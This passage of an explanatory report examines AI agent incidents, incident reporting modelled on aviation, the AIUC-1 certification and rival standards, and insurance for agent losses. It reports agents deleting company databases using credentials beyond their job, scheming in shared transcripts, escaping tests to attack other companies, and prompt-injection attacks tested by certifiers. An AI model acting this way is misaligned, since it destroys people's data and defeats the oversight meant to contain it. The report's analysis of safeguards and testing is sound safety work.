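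The registry is also weak evidence that approval steps reduce harm. Harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records where an agent needed approval and 54 per cent of those where it was fully autonomous, but the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are disclosures or demonstrations by researchers. The other two both involved harm. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, which is the information a standards committee would most want.

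### Two repositories with little overlap

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, two older repositories of AI incidents. Only six were in both, so the repositories held 30 distinct incidents between them, and each lacked at least a third of those.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If the two repositories had found incidents independently, the estimated total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, and 23 of those would be in neither repository. The real number is probably higher, because famous incidents are likely to enter both repositories and obscure ones neither. The estimate covers only incidents that could have reached the public, so it leaves out those that companies never mentioned to anyone.

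Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from these repositories into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent acting beyond what its user had delegated. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, so their total is not comparable with the registry's 487. All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the level of autonomy changed what people could do about the failure. The journalist could close the window, while Replit's user learned of the deletion only after it had happened. The researchers also wanted to record approval requirements, but incident reports rarely described them consistently.

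### Why a count needs exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. An invented example shows why counts are misleading without it. Two companies run agents that manage customers' files:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents in a year | 12 | 3 |
| Tasks completed | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 3 | 15 |
| Tasks in which the agent could delete files | 100,000 | 150,000 |
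| Incidents per million such tasks | 120 | 20 |

Company A reported more incidents than the other company, but only a fifth as many per task. If every incident was a deletion, it is fairer to count only the tasks in which the agent could delete something, and by that measure A's incident rate is six times the other company's. A third company that kept no logs might report no incidents and look safer than both.

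Counts over time have the same weakness. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found 698 cases of scheming (deceptive behaviour or disregard for instructions) in AI transcripts shared on X. The number of reports rose 4.9-fold in six months. If growth in the use of agents and in posting about them had together produced that increase, the underlying rate of scheming would not have changed. Counts of steamboat explosions before 1852 were misleading in the same way.

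Developers and hosting companies hold much of the missing information because their systems log sessions and commands. For example, they could publish how many live databases their agents had permission to change and how many the agents damaged, figures that no repository has.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood what their clearance allowed. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and just missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. OpenAI's first warning in May 2026 did not reach the right people even within one company.

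The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected such near misses in the United States since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences.

Reporters have two main protections. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it normally still waives the penalty, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

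Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports. They can phone the reporter to ask what happened, and then they destroy the link to that person's identity. When they see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the people who can fix it. The reports also go into a public database.

The system cannot measure how often incidents happen. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Authorities count flights, so aviation has excellent figures for exposure, but nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. If reports about one airport double, its runways may have become more dangerous, or pilots may be reporting a larger share of incidents. Calculating a rate requires a complete or properly sampled count of incidents as well as exposure, and a voluntary system doesn't supply that count.

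### Copying it for AI

Proposals for AI have borrowed parts of this model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. The combination makes sense because mandatory reports could give a fairly complete count of serious harms, while confidential ones could explain near misses that no law is likely to cover.

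Firms fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and they may also not want to look worse than competitors who disclosed nothing, or to reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Their staff may disagree about whether an event counts as an incident, as the wiki case showed, or may not notice the event at all.

The protections that work for pilots would remove only some of these obstacles. The FAA can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, which is what pilots mostly fear. But a deployer whose agent has deleted customers' data mostly fears being sued by them, and a regulator's promise does not prevent that. Legislators would have to protect the report itself from use in court, while still letting injured customers prove their case from the original logs.

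Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers would have recognised the Hugging Face attack however the report was anonymised. Confidential reporting would suit deployers better, because there are many of them and they make similar mistakes. An engineer who stops an agent just before it deletes a live database could work at almost any software company, but currently has no obvious place to report the incident.

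## AIUC-1 and the rival written standards for agents

Since 2025, companies that sell AI agents have been able to apply for a certificate designed for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, publishes the underlying standard, AIUC-1. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and argued that insurance could push vendors towards better practice. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a report on security controls that software startups commission from an accounting firm and show to large customers.

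One company owns the text of AIUC-1, so it is not a consensus standard in the strict sense. Outsiders do contribute, though. KPMG names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in its development, and counts more than 250 security leaders in AIUC's consortium. The Hartford Standards for boilers also came from a single insurer, and manufacturers adopted them a year later.

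### What AIUC-1 asks of a vendor

In July 2026 AIUC sent its requirements to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. The release of 15 July has 51 active requirements in six areas:

- **Data and privacy (8):** for example, limiting the data an agent can reach and keeping one customer's data from another.
- **Security (10):** resisting attacks and keeping the agent within its authorised privileges.
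- **Safety (12):** preventing and testing for harmful or out-of-scope output.
- **Reliability (4):** false output and unsafe use of tools.
- **Accountability (15):** logs, failure plans and named people who approve changes.
- **Society (2):** misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor should have and others that it may add. Requirement D003, for instance, is meant to stop an agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways. AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log every call. An auditor would look at the list of permitted tools, the transaction limits and the log. A tester would then try to get the agent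 to act outside its limits.

AIUC puts human approval for sensitive operations on its "may" list, which makes it optional. Flagging risky output for a human reviewer and letting users pause or stop the agent are also optional. A vendor could therefore earn the certificate without the approval step that PocketOS's founder demanded after an agent deleted his company's data. Leaving approval optional is defensible, since many people approve prompts without reading them. But none of the 51 requirements covers delayed deletion or backups the agent can't reach, and PocketOS recovered using an offsite backup.

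The certificate also covers a vendor's product, but the deployer decides much of what that product can access. AIUC acknowledged this limit to the FSB, saying that a provider's certificate does not show whether a bank has configured the agent properly in its own systems, and that the bank remains accountable.

### How the audit and the test proceed

According to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, the vendor first fixes any gaps in its controls. AIUC then attacks the running agent, for example by hiding instructions in its input or trying to make it leak data. Next, Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. Finally, AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

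The audit happens once a year and the technical tests at least once a quarter. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for auditors and earned the certificate in May, says there are thousands of test scenarios.

A buyer still has to find out what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC has since proposed definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it, but these were for the FSB's glossary. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model versions the auditor examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. For example, both of the society requirements allow a vendor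 to "implement or document" its guardrails.

Many of the certified companies sell to accountants and finance departments. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI product certified. The accounting-software company BlackLine followed in November 2026, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

More firms can now carry out the assessments. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November, and BSI, the British standards body, also offers the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, partnered with AIUC in October. Their joint product combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC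 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

That partnership may matter more than any single certificate. Large buyers already ask software vendors for SOC 2 reports, so AIUC-1 could spread through the same purchasing routine, much as the card-security standard spread through merchants' contracts with their banks.

### One false answer under four documents

Suppose a hotel chain's booking agent wrongly tells a guest that a late cancellation is refundable, and then pays the refund. Trout and colleagues count an invented refund policy from 2022 among the early incidents with this technology. AIUC-1 is one of four documents that the hotel or its vendor might use to prevent such an error.

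ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year, is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. STAR for AI, launched by the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a public registry of companies' answers to a questionnaire about AI controls. Its second level also requires an ISO 42001 certificate.

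| | What it asks about false answers | Who checks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards such as fact checks and citations, outside tests every three months, and a plan for errors that cost customers money | An accredited auditor checks the safeguards and AIUC tests the agent | A certified agent may still give false answers, because the text sets no maximum rate |
| ISO 42001 | The company must assess the risk, choose controls and monitor whether they work | An accredited certifier audits the company's management | The certifier need not test the agent's answers |
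| NIST's framework | The company should measure whether the system is valid and reliable | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | A company can say it follows the framework without proving it |
| STAR for AI | The company reports which controls it has | Mainly the company itself; a certifier audits its management at the second level | A control may exist and work badly |

NIST addresses this hazard more directly in a 2024 supplement on generative AI, where it calls false output "confabulation". It suggests that organisations check the sources and citations in a system's answers before and after deployment. This advice is useful and resembles the AIUC-1 safeguards, but no certificate requires it.

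AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires somebody outside the company to test the agent's answers. This is an advantage over a questionnaire, just as a hydrostatic test was better than asking a steamboat owner about the boiler. However, a boiler inspector had a formula for the highest safe pressure. AIUC-1 has no equivalent figure for false answers, so two certified booking agents could make errors at very different rates. AIUC says an assessment report should record the acceptance criteria, which a careful buyer would read.

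A single figure might not make sense for all agents anyway. One false answer in a thousand may be tolerable from an agent that recommends restaurants but far too many from one that advises on medicine doses.

ISO 42001 has a more established system for overseeing auditors than AIUC-1 does. Sensiba says that ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. AIUC accredits its own auditors. Zeltser recommends asking a vendor for both certificates, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the management around it.

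### OWASP's list and NIST's work on agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. They include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. The list helps testers decide what to try, and AIUC maps its own controls to the list. OWASP does not certify anyone against it, so a vendor that advertises "OWASP coverage" may have done anything from reading the list to testing every risk. The false refund also fits poorly in a list concerned mainly with security, though OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has an entry on misinformation.

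NIST has several projects on agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for evidence on agent security, and in February it launched its agent standards initiative and published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and authority. It is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. A draft profile from 2025, which Zeltser describes, covers the overlap between cybersecurity and AI risk. All of this is guidance or preparation for guidance, and deployers cannot get a certificate from it. It could still help certifiers later, because an auditor can check whether each agent has its own identity much more easily if vendors agree on how to issue identities.

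Two other bodies started related work in 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency set up a group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, according to Constantin (2026) in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-attested evidence from running agents. Such evidence could help an auditor trust a log, but it would not show whether the logged action was wise.

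### Do incidents change the text?

AIUC's partners say real failures shape the standard. Sensiba writes that the quarterly updates keep up with "real AI incidents", among other things, and Fieldguide says the test scenarios come from real-world incidents. Neither names an incident that led to a particular requirement or test.

The revisions give little support for the claim. ai-era.pages.dev, an anonymous wiki, reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 changed 26 requirements, about half the present number. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the January revision as clarifying existing requirements and adding controls for voice agents. AIUC also merged two requirements into others that quarter. According to the wiki, the second-quarter update focused on agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the security of MCP, a common method of connecting agents to tools. Incidents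 had made some of these subjects prominent, but researchers had also been warning about them.

Requirement A008 shows how hard it is to infer a link between an incident and a requirement. It deals with leaked credentials, and in April an agent used a stray credential to delete PocketOS's data. The July text contains A008 but does not mention PocketOS. It is also unclear whether A008 would have prevented the deletion, because it covers how vendors store credentials that users hand over, and the agent found this token in one of PocketOS's own files. Another requirement, which restricts an agent to approved services, comes closer to addressing what happened.

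The public announcement of the attack on Hugging Face cannot have influenced the July text, because it came a day after the release. AIUC had already listed one relevant precaution, isolated environments with network restrictions, among the controls that a vendor may add.

OWASP better documents the connection between incidents and the agent risks it lists. It keeps a table of published exploits and incidents, including the Replit deletion, and matches each to the risks it illustrates. Matching an incident to a risk afterwards doesn't prove that the incident prompted OWASP to list the risk, but it lets readers compare the list with what has gone wrong. AIUC could go further by citing, for each change to a requirement, the failure that prompted it and the test that now reproduces that failure.

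AIUC asked the FSB to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, which would make this easier. The classification would include which control prevented or limited the loss, a detail missing from most records in the Agent Incident Registry. AIUC also suggested tracking measures of exposure, such as how many financial actions an agent can start and the largest sum it can move.

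### Can tests keep pace with the models?

Quarterly revision is very fast compared with the National Electrical Code, which changes every three years. But Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 68 per cent between quarterly tests and eightfold between annual audits. They add that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so each new model may take on work where its mistakes matter more.

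These figures describe the most capable agents available. A certified product changes only when its vendor changes it, for example by replacing the model. AIUC-1 then requires the vendor to approve the change and test the product internally. It requires outside tests only every three months, so a certified agent could run for weeks on a model that no outsider has tested in that product. In its advice to the FSB, AIUC recommended that a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions should each trigger a new review of the affected controls. That rule would suit agents better than a fixed schedule, if the vendor reports its changes.

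Published test scores for a new model cannot replace a fresh assessment of the deployed agent. AIUC told the FSB that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is properly controlled. A score also depends on the situations the testers chose, which a given deployer's agent may meet often or rarely. A model that does well on a test of one failure, such as cheating on tasks, can still delete the wrong volume or invent a refund policy. A buyer could use the scores to rule out some models, then test the chosen agent with its real tools and permissions.

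### The certifier's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money when more agents pass has a reason to write easier requirements and run easier tests.

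Zeltser, like Weil, compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The auditors have a similar problem, because they compete for repeat business from the vendors who choose them. Zeltser has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits damage the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman replies that it only does assessments and doesn't sell advice. That removes one conflict of interest, but Schellman still depends on fees from the companies it audits.

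AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The summary of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman auditor, says that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". It also argues that auditors cannot turn the certificate into a formality, since an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or does not. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that AIUC plans to structure its financial incentives to avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom.

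The reply is partly convincing. Having to cover losses would give AIUC the same reason for care that Hartford Steam Boiler had, whereas rating agencies did not have to compensate investors whenever a rating proved wrong.

How far the comparison holds depends on who pays when a certified agent fails. If other insurers provide the money behind the policies, AIUC might lose only commission, future business and reputation. If a vendor buys the certificate but no insurance, its agent's failure leads to no insurance claim. Fees also arrive immediately, while losses may take years to appear, so a young company could grow quickly by issuing weak certificates before anybody noticed. Passing thousands of attacks also proves little if they are easy, and the company that designs the attacks decides how hard they are.

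AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and said banks should be free to use other assessment methods. It also warned that relying on a few certifiers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning would apply to AIUC-1 if it became the usual requirement, because one blind spot in its tests would then affect many products.

Outsiders could judge the conflict better from results than from arguments about incentives. The most useful figures would be how many agents fail the first test and how often certified agents later cause losses compared with similar uncertified ones. The second comparison could mislead, since vendors that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

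### Should governments license the verifiers?

One proposed remedy is to keep private certifiers but have a government license them. In the version Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that failed. Private regulators might update their tests faster than a government agency could, and could pay enough to hire AI specialists.

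Weil objects that developers would pick the most lenient verifier. A licence sets a minimum standard, but verifiers would still compete for developers who want to pass. The government could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences, but only if it could identify them. Serious failures may be too rare to expose them in time, and an agency able to repeat the tests itself would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to obtain from the market.

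The government could also stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

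This is good evidence that the choice of auditor matters, and a licensing scheme for AI could copy all three changes. But repeating the measurements would be harder. The second auditor in Gujarat could take another reading and compare it with a legal limit, while AI verifiers have no agreed limit for false answers or unsafe tool calls.

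## Insurers' exclusions and the first policies for AI agents

Most insurance policies that might pay for an AI agent's mistakes were written before companies used agents. If a hotel's booking agent invents refund terms and guests sue, the hotel's professional liability insurance may pay, because the policy covers mistakes in the hotel's services without mentioning AI. Insurers call this kind of unstated coverage silent cover. The law firm Fenwick gives two more examples: cyber policies that cover data breaches involving AI systems, and technology policies that cover liability for faulty software. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, adds that cyber or property insurance may cover a company's losses when an AI logistics platform fails.

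Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover. This estimate can only be rough, because insurers seldom ask about agents. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, found that underwriters collected little data on how customers use AI.

Insurers dislike silent cover partly because they receive no extra premium when a customer gives an agent work that people used to do. They may also have to go to court with customers over what an old policy means. Claims involving agents are scattered across cyber, professional and general liability policies, so managers cannot see how much risk has built up. This also slows the development of standards, because an insurer that cannot identify its agent claims cannot learn which precautions would have prevented them.

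### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. (It is unrelated to the body that publishes ISO 42001.) Its first generative AI exclusions for general liability policies became available in January 2026. These policies cover claims that a business injured someone, damaged property or caused certain other harms, such as defaming a competitor.

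The broadest version removes cover for all three kinds of harm, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. A narrower one, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. A third form, also from the Insurance Services Office, applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. Insurers can use any of these forms or none.

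The forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition covers both an agent built on a language model and a tool that drafts emails for a person to check. Trout and colleagues consider it workable for an exclusion but object that the two technologies carry very different risks.

These forms matter less for deleted data than their publicity suggests. CSIS reports that the same office had been removing digital losses from general liability policies since the 2000s. A company like PocketOS would therefore probably have had to claim under its cyber or professional policy anyway. The new forms will matter more as agents start to run machinery and buildings.

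W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed much broader wording. Its exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley introduced such exclusions for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. For example, shareholders might sue directors over a failed merger and allege, among other things, that the directors relied on an AI summary of the accounts. The insurer could cite the exclusion even if the summary was accurate or never existed. Courts have not settled how far such wording reaches.

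### Permission to exclude is not exclusion

The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives a lower approval rate of just over 41 per cent, from the research firm Insuraviews, with fewer than 1 per cent of filings rejected outright. The two rates may differ because many filings in the second count were still pending.

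Approval allows an insurer to use the wording, but a customer loses cover only when the insurer adds the exclusion to their policy, usually at renewal. AIG, for instance, filed an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that it might not be clear how widely insurers were using the exclusions until renewals came in, although one person it quoted expected rapid adoption. The share of businesses that have lost cover could therefore be much smaller than the 80 per cent figure, which describes what regulators allowed.

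Many businesses may not notice the change. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurers, reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. More than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Even if they were right in 2025, they may lose that cover at a later renewal.

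The table that CSIS uses to illustrate the industry's retreat is weak evidence of one. It comes from the same Geneva Association report and shows 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and insurance policy as excluded. But it is adapted from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions, and many of its gaps have nothing to do with AI. For example, insurance against employees' discrimination claims would not pay for a product recall, whatever the cause.

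### Nine criteria of insurability

Jia and colleagues assessed whether insurers can cover generative AI using nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Failures may be systematic, and few tools exist to validate the systems |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
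| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and lost reputation can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There is little history, and uses vary widely |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
| Premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
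| Coverage limits | The maximum payout is high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Legality | The law permits the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

In their summary, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three worst failures. CSIS is inconsistent. Its opening list includes loss frequency instead of average loss, but its detailed discussion gives the same three as the Geneva Association. Jia and colleagues expect enough losses in the medium term to estimate how often they happen, which may be why they judged frequency less harshly.

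They describe the ratings as subjective, and the exercise covers all generative AI, not just agents. Some of the difficulty also comes from treating very different losses as one risk. CSIS argues that AI has no typical loss, comparing the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over copyright. An insurer that covered only booking agents would face a much narrower range of losses.

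A deployment standard could help most with information asymmetry, by giving insurers test results and logs. But even if insurers had perfect information about each deployer, many deployers could still suffer losses at the same time.

### When many clients fail together

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year. Its expected losses are 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million, however the clients' losses are related. If the losses are independent, their standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from $10 million, is:

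$$\$1\text{ million} \times \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx \$3.1\text{ million}$$

The picture changes if clients depend on the same AI model and a fault in it makes them all fail together.

| How clients' losses are related | Expected loss | Standard deviation | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | About $3 million | Under 1% chance of losing more than $20 million |
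| Three equal groups, each of which fails as a whole | $10 million | About $57 million | About 3% chance of losing $333 million or more |
| All fail together | $10 million | About $99 million | 1% chance of losing $1 billion |

If clients' losses were independent, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100 by keeping $20 million available. If all its clients could fail together, it would need $1 billion to be sure of paying them. Assuming the investors who put up that money want 5 per cent a year, each client would pay the $10,000 expected loss plus about $1,000 if losses were independent, or plus $50,000 if all the clients could fail together. Few clients would buy the policy at the higher price, although their own risk is the same.

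The middle row simplifies the present market. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more than 80 per cent of the market for models that businesses build on. Real failures are less uniform than those in the example. In the PocketOS case, a client using the same model with a narrower token would have kept its data. But even if only a tenth of each client's 1 per cent risk came from a common fault, the insurer would still face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion.

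Trout and colleagues think this danger is low or manageable for now but will grow as companies give agents more important work. They suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. To enforce the exclusion, a claims adjuster would have to determine whether a loss came from the model or from something the deployer did, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model without the deployer's software. The adjuster would need good logs to do this.

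Such an exclusion would also leave deployers exposed, because they can recover little from the developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that had paid $60,000 and lost $1 million could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, with exceptions such as some intellectual property claims.

### The first policies that name AI

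Insurers sell affirmative cover for AI, which expressly includes AI risks, but the market remains small and specialist. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, took out a policy linked to AIUC-1 in February 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and its audits and tests give the underwriter far more information than a questionnaire would. CSIS names ElevenLabs as a policyholder but does not give the policy's limit or premium, so it is unclear whether certification made the cover cheaper.

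Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than a target agreed with the customer, such as a maximum error rate. Its experts examine the system first, and Jia and colleagues report that the price depends on the model's error rate. Customers can claim for their own financial losses even if nobody has sued them. The policy suits tasks with answers that someone can check, such as screening mortgage applications, which one of the insured tools does. It is less suited to rare disasters, because an agent that completes 99.99 per cent of its tasks correctly could be well within its target and still delete a database.

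Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, backed by two insurers in the Lloyd's market, for losses from false output, poor performance or breaches of regulation. It began by assessing the quality of AI models and selling performance warranties on them, according to Carrier Management (2025). CFC instead added AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026, so customers do not need to buy a separate policy.

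Some affirmative policies leave out ordinary deployers. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. The insurer can examine a model more easily when the customer controls it.

PYMNTS reports that separate AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover.

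More than 90 per cent of respondents to the Geneva Association's survey wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution, since survey respondents don't have to pay. They also found that interest was highest among heavy users and firms that had already suffered severe failures. An insurer that cannot identify these riskier customers has to charge everyone an average price, which may drive the careful ones away.

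### How cyber insurers responded to the summer of 2026

Cyber policies usually cover a security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause the same damage using access that its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a case in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent instead exploits one and exposes private data. This case involves no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

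MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording by late August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it would still cover an ordinary cyber incident caused by AI. But some insurers were discussing narrow exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many customers. If an agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision, some might refuse to treat that as a cyber event.

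These disputes can depend on small details of wording. CSIS cites advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might not cover an agent's actions. In the PocketOS case, an insurer could plausibly describe the deletion as either authorised or unauthorised, because the token was valid and belonged to the company, but nobody had given it to the agent for that job.

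The summer's incidents did not prompt every change. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents, six days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

### Does any insurer reward a specific precaution?

No insurer appears to have published a discount, or a condition of cover, for a specific agent precaution such as narrow credentials or backups the agent cannot reach. Some insurers come close. Munich Re bases its price on the error rate, which rewards customers for having fewer errors however they achieve this. Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer questions about how they govern their AI, but this does not oblige customers to have an approval step. A policy linked to AIUC-1 could make that standard's mandatory controls matter to an insurer, though the standard makes human approval of sensitive actions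 optional.

Insurers do this elsewhere. Trout and colleagues cite cyber discounts of up to 25 per cent for strong security, including multi-factor authentication and sound backups, and price differences of up to about 40 per cent in nuclear insurance based on engineers' safety reports. For agents, they only recommend such discounts. They also list what underwriters should ask:

- whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them
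- what the agent can access, and what logs the company keeps
- how often human reviewers overrule the agent
- who is responsible for AI risk, and what powers that person has

Insurers could fairly easily turn one precaution in their report, the "rule of two", into a condition of coverage. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and communicating externally or making major changes. An agent that reads incoming emails and can search customer records should therefore not be able to send messages. Then, if an email contains a hidden instruction to leak the records, the agent cannot send them out. An underwriter could check the agent's permissions to see whether it follows the rule. The rule would not have protected PocketOS, because an agent needs only the ability to make major changes to delete a database by mistake.

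Insurers may already be negotiating such terms privately, particularly with large customers. Private terms could still protect those customers, but other deployers cannot learn from them and a standards committee cannot copy them.

### Will cover for AI develop?

Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect fears about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that silent cover already exists and predict that affirmative cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They also want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, since difficulty insuring one need not affect another. For example, insurers might cover injuries caused by AI long before they agree on how to cover its false statements.

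Their account of how cyber insurance grew is sound, though they may overstate the market's size. They put it at $16.5 billion in the United States alone, while Munich Re estimated nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Claims Journal. Exclusions could help affirmative cover grow, because companies that lose silent cover may pay to replace it. An executive at Munich Re, which sells affirmative cover, predicts this.

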